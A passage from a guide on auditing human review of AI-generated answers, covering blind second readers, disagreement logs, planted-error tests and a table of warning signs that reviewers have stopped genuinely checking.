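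The audit should include answers that received only a quick reading. If the engineer's team finds a change to log retention among them, someone wrongly assumed the change could be undone, and that mistake matters even if the AI's answer was right. For long documents, a second person can mark the decisive claims without seeing the first person's marks. The two should then discuss any claim that only one of them marked.

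Teams should also log every disagreement between a blind answer and the AI, and who turned out to be right. After some months, the log shows how often each expert catches a wrong answer and on which subjects. It can't reveal errors that the expert and the AI share, so the random audit is still necessary.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies using AI in their own AI research record what kind of human review each output had, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects turned up and when. The time of discovery is especially useful in any field, because it shows whether the team is finding most errors during review or leaving them for customers or patients to find.

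### Signs that the routine is failing

People can keep filling in the record long after they have stopped checking. The signs of this listed below are inferred from how the routine works, not from measurements, and most can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Review times keep shrinking | Someone now pastes the source next to each claim | Plant errors and see whether reviewers still catch them |
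| A reviewer never disagrees with the AI | The AI is very accurate on these questions | Source-check a random share of that reviewer's approvals |
| Second experts always agree with the first | The cases were not really borderline | Ask whether they saw the first verdict |
| Nobody ever records "unresolved" | The sources are unusually clear | Reopen a few difficult cases |
| Nearly every answer gets only a quick reading | The work really is low-stakes | Ask someone outside the team to name the worst result |

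If one AI answer in 20 is wrong and a reviewer catches four out of five wrong answers, the chance of 100 approvals in a row is less than 2 percent. When a reviewer does approve 100 in a row, either the AI makes fewer errors than the team thought or the reviewer misses more of them, and the source checks will show which.

Review times are easiest to judge against the least time the work could take. If opening a record and finding the passage takes at least a minute, someone who logs 30 source checks in ten minutes can't have done them all. The reviewer may have too many claims to check in too little time, in which case telling them to be more careful won't help. The team should give them fewer claims, starting with those the decision depends on.
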